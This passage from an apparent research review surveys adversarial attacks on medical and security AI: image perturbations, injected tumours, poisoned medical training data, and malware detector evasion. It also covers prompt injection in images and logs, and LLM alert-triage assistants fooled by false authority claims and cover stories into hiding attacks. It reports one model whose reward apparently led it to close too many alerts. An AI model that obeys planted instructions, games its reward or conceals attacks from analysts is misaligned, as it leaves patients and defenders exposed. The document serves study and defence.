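Attackers can also choose when to change a reading. A sensor that freezes for one random hour of the day has about a 4% chance of being frozen at any given moment. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of a glucose monitoring system in which the attacker breaks into the radio link between the meter and the controller and changes readings at mealtimes, when they affect the insulin dose. They also cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals have known critical security flaws.

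An attacker can disguise an attack as an ordinary fault or as normal data. If an intruder replays an hour of a patient's normal heart readings, the signal varies naturally, so a check for frozen values would accept it. A signed time stamp would expose the replay unless the intruder controls the device that signs it.

But ordinary faults do not always cancel out either. The Libre sensors in the 2025 recall all read too low, and darker skin raised the readings of all five oximeters. Tests with independent random noise would miss these faults, just as they miss attacks. Engineers could instead shift every reading from one type of sensor in the same direction, or remove a whole laboratory's results at once, and see which patients the model then fails to flag. Such a test would cover faults that have already hurt people, though it would still not find the worst combination an attacker could construct.

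## What attacks have achieved against medical decision support

In laboratory tests, researchers have made medical models misread every image in a test set and have added tumours to scans that radiologists accepted as real. How far these results apply to hospitals depends on what access the attacker had and whether a doctor looking at the same material would have noticed the attack. Most of the experiments used research models, not products in clinical use.

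### Changes that fool only the model

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reported an early test across several specialties. The researchers trained three models on public data, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. One simulated attacker had full access to each model and used projected gradient descent, the step-by-step search described earlier, to find faint changes to the images. Another could not see inside the target model, so designed the changes on a substitute and then used them against the target. The researchers also tested visible patches pasted onto the images.

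| Accuracy | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, designed on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Patch designed on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

When the attacker had full access, the faint changes also produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. The substitute attacks are more realistic, although the attacker still knew the target's architecture. Patches cut from ordinary images did much less damage than the designed ones, so the designed patches did more than cover part of the image. A designed patch works on any image, so someone could attach it to a camera lens without touching the hospital's computers, but anyone who looked at the photograph would see it.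 Finlayson and colleagues described the faint changes as imperceptible but did not report testing this on human readers.

Attacks also work against networks that read electrocardiograms. Han and colleagues (2020) had full access to a network that detects irregular rhythms in single-lead recordings. They report that their attack changed the network's classification of 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly. They used smoothed changes that look physiologically plausible, and they describe these changes as invisible to expert readers.

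In a 2021 mammography experiment, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, a generative model altered the parts of each image that mattered most for the diagnosis. The diagnostic software then misdiagnosed 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists tried to identify the altered images, and each spotted between 29% and 71% of them. Radiologists in an ordinary clinic would probably catch fewer because they would not be looking for tampering.

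*Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024) reports attacks on a model that uses a woman's mammograms from several visits. The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attacks lowered the AUC from 0.704 to between 0.205 and 0.531, so some made the model much worse than guessing. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to between 0.548 and 0.634 and reduced it slightly on clean images, to 0.685.

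An attack could also affect patients without altering their images. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested software that stands in for a human reader when staff tune a CT scanner's settings. Changing images too faintly for a person to see made the software misclassify ones it had read correctly. If staff chose poor settings as a result, every later scan on that machine could be worse.

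### Where the 6.4% figure comes from

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained separate models to distinguish cancerous lesions from others in CT, mammography and MRI images. When an attacker had full access to the models, the MRI model classified only 6.4% of lesions correctly, the mammography model 23.9% and the CT model 25.6%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* repeats these figures. The last row of the table is calculated from the accuracy on unaltered images.

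| | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in the dataset | 2,600 | 1,696 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Error rate before the attack | 24.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |

The attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer from all three models. Each model chooses between only two answers, so if all its answers were reversed, only the ones that were originally wrong would be correct, and its accuracy would equal its original error rate. The MRI model's accuracy under attack matches its original error rate exactly, and the other two models match theirs to within about a point. The MRI model therefore probably scored lowest because it had made the fewest mistakes before the attack, not because it was the most fragile.

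The medical models were more fragile than a model that Joel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. That model kept 71.9% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by as much as in the medical images. Against changes half that size, adversarial training raised the MRI model's accuracy from 24.3% to 87.2%. Leaving out the fifth of MRI images whose classifications were easiest to change raised accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 98.8%. A hospital could send those images straight to a radiologist. The researchers did not report testing whether radiologists could see the attacks.

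### Scans that deceive radiologists too

*Jekyll* (2021) points out that if an attacker alters a healthy X-ray so that a model classifies it as diseased, a radiologist can see that it still looks healthy. An attacker who wants to deceive both has to change what the image shows.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a public collection of 888 CT scans to train one network to add large lung nodules and another to remove them. Each network repaints a small block of the scan to fit the surrounding tissue. Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and judged 94% of those with removed nodules to be healthy. Once they knew about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. A lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every altered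 case.

The warning helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, perhaps because a radiologist can closely examine a suspicious nodule but not one that has been erased. Adversarial training would not solve this, because the altered scan does show a tumour, or lacks one, and a model that reads it perfectly will still be wrong about the patient. An earlier scan, a biopsy or a repeat scan on another machine might expose the tampering, but doctors sometimes treat patients based on one scan.

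With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans. They hid a small device on the radiology department's network and intercepted the scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent without effective encryption. They learned that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment cannot handle encryption. In an internet search, they also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archives exposed online.

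This study is the strongest evidence of a practical danger to medical images because the researchers tested both getting into a hospital and deceiving doctors, although they tested them separately. The sample of three readers was also small, and 70% of the scans they read were altered, which no hospital would expect in practice.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to corrupt a medical model without entering a hospital if the model learns from text on the open internet. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by planting false medical claims in a widely used collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the text made models trained on it more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by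 its test scores would not have noticed the poisoning. A filter that compared answers with a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The researchers trained models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the study does not show how well the attack would work on those.

Poisoning can also target one group of patients. Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, changed labels on chest X-rays from diseased to healthy, but only for patients of a chosen age or sex. The trained models then missed disease more often in that group, while their overall performance barely changed. The attack required changing the labels but not the images.

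Small groups are especially vulnerable because an attacker has to change few records. Suppose a group supplies 200 of 10,000 training scans, and 100 of those show disease. An attacker who relabels half of the diseased scans changes only 50 labels, or 0.5% of the dataset. If the hospital rechecks 100 labels at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding any altered ones, and it may mistake a single wrong label for an ordinary error. Rechecking 100 labels from this group alone would almost certainly find several.

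### False details and hidden instructions

An attacker may only need to plant text in a patient's file to manipulate a language model that reads it. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images and gave the images to four commercial models, without access to the models' internals. In a set of 594 attacks, all four models were susceptible, and the instructions were not obvious to human observers.

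Omar and colleagues (2025) planted false facts instead of instructions. Each of their 300 short patient descriptions contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A cautionary instruction lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But language models still process instructions and data as a single sequence of text, which is the weakness David C described.

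*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) examined how realistic such tests are. Two physicians reviewed 33 studies found in a search that ended in September 2025. They judged that 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in routine care, three were mixed and 19 were implausible. They judged 15 of those 19 implausible because the test required someone to deceive the model. The hidden instructions and the invented details both fell into this group.

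The review is weak evidence against attacks because it defines deception as implausible, and every attack involves deception. Chang and colleagues wanted to know how models cope with the ordinary uncertainty of medicine, and they recommend using both kinds of test. Whether an attack is plausible depends on who could add text to a patient's file and what they would gain. Patients, referring clinics and outside laboratories can all add some. False details can also get there by accident, for example when a patient misremembers the name of a drug, so Omar and colleagues' result matters even if nobody attacks.

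The review also found that nearly all the studies gave a model one isolated question, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new results arrive. This criticism applies to attack research too, because a later blood test might expose a planted detail, or the model might keep repeating it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a 2026 audit of 16 models, alters exam questions that each model has already answered correctly, so not knowing the original answer cannot explain an error. It also uses open-ended cases developed by 262 physicians.

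### Finding out who was in the training data

An attacker can use membership inference to determine whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. This can be harmless if the training data came from the general population, but if it came only from cancer patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they had cancer.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk for individual patients. They used seven datasets of X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart traces and emergency department records. The attack relies on the fact that models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about half of the models had trained on any given record. They then calculated a score for each record:

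score = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence among models trained on the record, and m₀ and s₀ are the same figures for models not trained on it. Confidence is on a log-odds scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The score is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the attacker always succeeds.

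In an invented example, both standard deviations are 0.8. A typical patient has means of 1.1 and 1.0, which give a score of 0.54. A patient with a rare condition has means of 3.0 and 1.0, which give 0.96. If one patient in 1,000 resembles the second, the average score across all patients is still 0.54. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the attack hardly works.

In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found that the attack's average success was close to guessing, but that it worked much better on a small subset of patients. Larger models exposed more of these patients. On the skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest network to about one in ten for a much larger one. The larger network was also better at diagnosis, so hospitals may have to give up some accuracy to protect privacy.

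Some groups faced more risk than others. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared about 2.3 times as often as in the whole dataset, and Black patients appeared 1.3 times as often. Among the most exposed mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often, although the models had learned only to rate breast density. Small groups tended to be more exposed, probably because a model has fewer similar patients to learn from and so depends more on each one.

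The attacker needs access only to the model's predictions, but must already have at least part of the patient's record. For some emergency patients, age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough. The researchers also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using one other public model for comparison and no special hardware. The attacks' average scores were 0.61 and 0.65. These scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the patients in each model's training data came from different hospitals than the patients outside it.

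An earlier study, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), was more reassuring because it found no clear separation between patients inside and outside the training data of a health-record model. However, it also recommended testing individuals, and Knolle and colleagues' results suggest that an overall comparison could miss the few patients who are exposed. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* likewise reports that rare sequences are the most vulnerable in language models, which can sometimes reproduce training text word for word.

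Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any one record's influence, reduced the risk in Knolle and colleagues' tests. Removing the risk for everyone would require limiting each patient's influence, not just each record's, because one patient may contribute many records. Hospitals have not widely adopted such tools, according to Physics World (2026).

The same dependence on individual patients' records can affect diagnosis even without an attack. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training a model on a patient's old records shifts its predictions for that patient's later records, even after the patient's health has changed. Someone who contributed healthy scans to a training set might therefore get a falsely reassuring result years later.

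### Who would gain from an attack

Fraud is probably the most believable motive, because medical fraud is already common. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. They also describe a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

An insurer might try to prevent such fraud by requiring a model to check from a photograph that surgery is necessary, but a dishonest doctor could alter the photograph before submitting it. Raff and colleagues objected that someone able to alter a scan could usually just change the patient's record. Here, a false record would not be enough, because the photograph must also pass the model's check. The doctor needs no illicit access and could choose borderline cases on which experts already disagree. Submitting another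 patient's photograph would be simpler but riskier, because medical images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could check for reuse.

Other organisations could have similar incentives. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an insurer might alter mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for operations, and that a drug company might alter the scans used to measure tumours in a trial. All of these scenarios are hypothetical and depend on insurers and regulators giving a model's answer much more authority than a doctor's second opinion.

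Mirsky and colleagues list motives for attacking a chosen patient, including murder, insurance fraud and forcing a political candidate to withdraw. Some of these attacks could succeed even if doctors never treated the false tumour, because months of follow-up scans might frighten the patient enough. They also describe a ransom scheme in which criminals alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. The hospital would have to treat every recent scan as suspect, so a handful of changes could disrupt the care of thousands of patients. Raff and colleagues argue that ordinary ransomware is still easier.

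### Attacks outside the laboratory

No criminal altered a real patient's data to mislead a clinical model in any of these studies. The hospital intrusion came closest, but it was authorized and used a dummy. The lack of criminal cases is only modest evidence of safety, because a successful attack would usually look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

Public lists of AI incidents do not settle the matter either, because they can mix experiments with crimes. The OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes Knolle and colleagues' study as documenting "actual privacy breaches", but the researchers had audited models trained on existing research datasets.

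A more useful figure would be the share of scans that change between the scanner and the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image, a short code that changes if any pixel does. Software could check the image the model received against this code. If 30,000 scans all matched, the hospital could be about 95% confident that attackers had altered fewer than one in 10,000. The scanner would need to sign the code or send it by a separate route, because an intruder on the network could otherwise replace both the image and its code. The check would miss a patch on a lens or a compromised scanner.

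For each mismatch, investigators would need to know whether the change altered the model's answer, whether staff acted on that answer and what happened to the patient. They would also need the total number of scans checked, which adverse event reports lack. Insurers could run a similar check on the images doctors submit. For language models, hospitals could keep the exact text and images the model received, including anything a human reader would not see, and search them for planted instructions.

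Incident data will help much less with membership inference, because the attack can succeed with a single query that looks like normal use, and the patient may never learn of it. Hospitals will have to rely mainly on audits before release that report results for individual patients as well as the average.

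## What attacks have achieved against security decision support

Malware detectors exist because people write malware, and those people have good reason to find out what a detector misses. They can change their methods whenever the vendor changes the model. A hospital, by contrast, can reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever attack its scan reader.

They also face a different constraint from someone who alters a scan. An altered program can look completely different, but it must still run and do the same damage.

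### Programs that must still work

A detector typically turns a program into a list of numbers, for example to record which system functions the program calls, and a model scores the list. *REPLICANT* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change these numbers directly from attacks that change the program itself. Changing the numbers works much like changing the pixels in an image, but the attacker may be unable to build a working program that produces the changed numbers.

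The size of a change is also a poor measure of the threat, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Changes to a photograph have to stay small so that people still see the same thing in it. A file is malicious if it does harm, whatever it looks like, so an attacker who changes 1,000 bytes may still have working malware. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes to help them compare defences.

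Attackers must keep a malicious program working when they modify it, and this constraint can also protect the defender. *Phantomware* (2026) considers the set of all working variants of one malicious program. If a detector recognises every variant in that set, the attacker cannot evade it with a working version of that program.

Researchers have often overlooked this constraint. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran original and altered Android apps on a real phone and compared the system calls each made. Only 8 of 50 apps altered by an earlier method, ADE, still behaved like the originals. For another method, AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 did. Excluding the apps that did not lowered AdvDroidZero's success rate against one detector from 84% to an estimated 48%.

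The paper's own method left 46 of 50 apps working. With at most ten queries per app, it fooled research detectors in 96% of cases on an older dataset and 85% on a newer one. Allowing for broken apps lowers those rates to about 88% and 78%. The method roughly halved detections on VirusTotal, which runs files through many commercial scanners.

### The Cylance bypass

In the 2019 attack on Cylance's antivirus product, researchers altered malicious files by adding words from a video game that the model was strongly biased in favour of. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

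CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, and as 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would need to try only about two files on average to get one through.

Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and issued a patch within three days. The patch added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still bypass the model by manipulating the remaining features. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed, but on 7 September an update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Skylight Cyber researchers' own account, reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

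### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most academic attacks follow a gradient, as described in the section on robust models. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that criminals have easier methods. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from a gradient-based attack. They also examined the commercial phishing detector described earlier, which gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages simply differed from anything in its training data.

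Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, and usually has to get past several layers of a working product. Researchers tend to measure cost by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. If working time costs more than queries, the third-placed team's attack may have been cheaper.

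Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can rarely see such a detector's gradients or query it, so simple changes made without that access are more realistic.

Gmail was an exception. It used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send the file to a malware scanner specialised for that type. Google had published the same model, with the same settings, as open-source software, so Nasr and colleagues could compute gradients on their own computers. They fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. A malicious document might then go to a scanner built for Windows programs. With Gmail's permission, they showed that some altered files got through the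 whole system, but the 90% success rate is for Magika alone.

The researchers then helped Google strengthen the model. A well-resourced attacker now succeeds against the version in use only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. Because the attackers in this case were researchers, it does not contradict the claim that criminals avoid gradient-based attacks. But it weakens the reason for that claim, since fooling one published model was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner.

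### Research detectors and commercial products

*PhantomCall* (2026) reports an attack that changes the structure of Windows malware without removing any of its original code. The attacker can only submit files and read the detector's scores. The attack evaded three research detectors 85% to 100% of the time, and 86% to 97% of the tested evasive files kept their malicious behaviour.

The researchers then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with four antivirus products. Between 14% and 18% got past Bitdefender, Microsoft Defender and Norton, which also use clues the attack left untouched. About 74% got past ClamAV, which relies on known byte patterns. The attack had been tuned on research models, so someone who tuned it on a commercial product might do better. Even at a 14% success rate, an attacker who sends ten different files has a 79% chance of getting at least one through, if the results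 are independent.

| Target | Attacker's access | Success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019 | Copy of the product | 50% to about 90% | Patched in three days, home edition still open in September |
| Gmail's file-type model, 2025 | Full model | 90% with 13 bytes changed | 20% with 50 bytes changed |
| Research detectors, 2026 | Queries with scores | 85% to 100% | 26% to 83% after retraining on attacks |

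Retraining helped the research detectors much less than the repair helped Gmail's model. Simple rules that checked for the attack's structural traces caught every altered file, but they also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless ones. A company that receives 10,000 harmless files a day would get 950 to 1,740 false alarms a day.

In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), adding 20 entries to a program's list of system functions cut a research detector's recall, the share of malware it caught, from 87.5% to 30%. The number of commercial scanners on VirusTotal that flagged the altered files also fell, by 54.5% on average. At that rate, if 40 scanners flagged a file before the change, about 18 would still flag it afterwards, so whether it got through would depend on which product the victim had.

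Results also vary with the attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several published evasions on MalConv, a research model that reads a program's raw bytes. Adding random or harmless padding evaded it at most 1% of the time. *PhantomCall* evaded another version of MalConv almost every time.

### Network traffic and physical sensors

Defenders often add a second detector that looks for signs of a known attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two that perform well. Both monitor the timing between packets, which is the only thing the attack changes. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could alter something else, and they did not test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them.

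An intruder may escape detection by using a new type of attack, without having to fool the model. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems and wrote ten types of attack after tuning the detection rules. The tuned rules had caught 85% of the earlier types but only 22% of the new ones. A method that also connected weak signals from related accounts and machines fell from 97% to 30%. On real login records, the methods found the activity of a team hired to play intruders only once within the daily limit on false alarms.

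Many detectors for physical sensors have a related weakness. They learn what normal sequences of readings look like and flag anything else. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, point out that an attacker can evade these detectors by replacing the true readings with a different normal sequence. For example, a radar measures distance by timing an echo. An attacker who records the pulse and replays it one microsecond late makes an aircraft seem 150 metres further away, and gradually increasing the delay makes the aircraft appear to follow another plausible path.

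The proposed repair predicts each reading from earlier trusted ones and rejects readings that stray too far from the prediction. In simulations with an attacker who did not know about this check, the system did almost as well as one given the identities of the false sensors. Further checks limited the damage from an attacker who did know. The method assumes clean training data, and the experiments involved vehicles that share sensor data.

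Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, study systems in which several models together control physical equipment. They describe each system as a set of states. A car, for example, may be keeping its lane, slowing, parking or stopped. In each state, the attacker has some chance of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the system behaves normally. A standard planning method finds the best action for the attacker to attempt in each state.

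Suppose an attacker wants a car to stop and gets one attempt at each step. Making it slow down first works 80% of the time, and stopping it from there works 30% of the time, for an overall chance of 24%. Making it park first works only 50% of the time, but stopping it from there works 90% of the time, for an overall chance of 45%. The attacker does better by making the car park first, even though that step is harder, so an engineer who tested each model separately might protect the wrong one. The work is still in progress, and Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the states and the chances of success. They did not attack a real system.

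None of these studies measured an attack on baggage screening. A smuggler controls what goes into the bag and how it is packed but normally cannot edit the X-ray image, so success rates from malware studies are weak evidence of the risk to screening. The CERT Coordination Center notes that researchers have deceived facial recognition models similar to Cylance's. The tax-office fraud described earlier is better evidence of a practical threat, but those criminals did not search for weak points in a model.

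### Assistants that read what intruders write

A language model that sorts alerts can make serious errors without being attacked. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in two small sets of 100 and 35 alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task in which the model had to search the logs for evidence itself. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of 225 attack alerts.

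One reason was that the models often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When the searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An intruder who avoids leaving logs could benefit from this without writing any text for the model to read. Asking a model to review its own answer made the decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

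Tsegai and colleagues then had one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it and a third judge between them. They required more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This reduced missed attack alerts to 3.1% (7 of 225), but the share of all alerts sent to analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning in one recorded scenario, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

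Intruders can also put text directly into the data these assistants read. A server may log the web address an intruder requests or the username they try, and an email's headers come from its sender. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted misleading text in such fields and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority did 68% of the time. That rate fell to 15% when the software marked the fields as untrusted.

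The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the log's formatting made it omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries without defences, and in 27% to 75% with them. These summaries rarely said explicitly that the attack was harmless, so software that searched for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

Newer models resist planted instructions better, but a plausible cover story can still work. Canale tested Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, on the simulated company. Both removed about 90% of false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. Fixed planted instructions had almost no effect. A second language model then wrote cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance, and tried again whenever one failed. Among attacks that the smaller model had not already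 dismissed, this succeeded 22% of the time on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded 17% of the time on the first attempt, and up to three more attempts did not raise that rate.

Training can encourage a model to close too many alerts. In one experiment, Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm, took away 1 for closing an attack, and gave 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it to an analyst scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, though few security teams would ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being real. After training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36%. The reward is a plausible cause, but the experiment could not confirm it.

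Fixed rules about what the model may close worked better. In the final design, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the model hid none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it hid 4 of 23 attacks. Cover stories hid none of the seven attacks tested, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 35%.

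### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also bury a real alert among false ones. MITRE D3FEND's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* lists this tactic and a newer form of it, in which AI agents flood a person with requests for approval.

Suppose a company records a million events a day, including 10 attacks. Its detector flags 9 of the attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms. The team can review 1,200 alerts a day, so it sees all 9. An attacker then increases the false alarms to 5,000. If the team picks 1,200 of the 5,009 alerts at random, it reviews 24% of them and sees about 2 of the 9 attacks on average, with about an 8% chance of seeing none.

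The detector still flags 90% of attacks, and its accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%. Reviewing the highest-scored alerts first would help, provided false alerts score lower than real ones. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert or skim by severity, which creates blind spots that intruders can exploit. These practices may continue after the flood of alerts ends.

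A language model could filter the queue first. In the table, it is assumed to remove 90% of false alarms and 31% to 44% of real attacks, as in Canale's tests without the fixed rules.

| | Alerts for the team | Attacks the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,009 | 9 |
| Normal day, model filters first | About 105 | 5 to 6 |
| Flood | 5,009 | About 2 |
| Flood, model filters first | About 505 | 5 to 6 |

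The filter more than doubles the number of attacks the team sees during the flood, but on a normal day it causes the team to miss about a third or more of the attacks they would otherwise see. With these figures, the filter becomes worthwhile somewhere between 1,700 and 2,200 alerts a day, so the team might switch it on only above that level. An attacker who knew this could start a flood to get the filter switched on, then use a cover story to get past it.

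Growth can have the same effect as a flood. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks one pipeline found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Ordinary software can also cause floods. In separate tests on real files, MalConv sent 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools for further inspection, but 29.9% of those built with unfamiliar ones.

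### What an attack costs in late 2026

AI has made attack attempts much cheaper to produce and vary. The contest teams of 2021 relied on their own expertise, while a language model can now write a cover story, read the result and try again. Canale paid between $0.0008 and $0.009 for each alert a model assessed. If an attacker's calls cost about the same, eight attempts would cost less than 8 cents. *PhantomCall* used automated search, without a language model, to produce evasive variants of malicious files. At its strictest threshold, it produced about 945 variants an hour against MalConv and about 30 an hour against a detector that analyses program structure.

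The cost of finding out whether an attempt worked has not fallen as much. The simulated attacker saw every verdict, but a real intruder seldom learns whether an assistant closed an alert. An attacker who buys an antivirus product, however, can run it privately and see each result. AI has therefore probably lowered the cost of attacking products that anyone can buy or download more than the cost of attacking a company's private alert system. The total saving is hard to estimate because researchers rarely report costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found only three papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 that gave a figure in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

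### Whether attackers target the model or go round it

As in medicine, a database of known incidents cannot settle this question. Investigators would learn more by recording, for every confirmed intrusion, whether the model received data on the attacker's activity, what score it assigned and what happened to any alert. An intrusion through a computer that sends no logs bypassed the model. So did an intrusion whose alert nobody read, unless the attacker had caused the backlog of alerts. The records should include intrusions discovered in other ways, such as through a ransom demand, because alerts alone would leave out the intrusions the model missed.

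A low score would not prove that someone had targeted the model. Stronger evidence would be a series of nearly identical files whose scores fell step by step, or added text and code that served only to change the score. To test an assistant, investigators could remove the attacker's wording from the log and check whether the verdict changed.

Vendors could also privately run a second detector that is equally accurate on ordinary malware but trained differently. If criminals are tuning their files against the product on sale, those files should get past it much more often than past the private detector, whereas both should miss malware that is merely new at similar rates. Files that evade one model often evade others, so a small difference would not rule out targeting. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested an adversarially trained detector on live software packages, which provides some of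 the material for this comparison.

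## Whether confidence scores, abstention and explanations give warning

Each of the four views relies on some signal that advice is unreliable. A robust model that still errs under attack should at least report low confidence. A system with a fallback needs a monitor to trigger it, a doctor needs a reason to doubt a score, and an engineer needs some sign that a sensor has frozen. The usual signals are the model's confidence, its abstentions, a separate attack detector and an explanation of the answer. An attacker who knows about a signal can try to corrupt either the signal alone or both the signal and the answer.

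### Measuring whether confidence is informative

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. Its confidence averages 95% on 600 of them, and 93% of those answers are right. On the other 400, its confidence averages 70%, and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.052.

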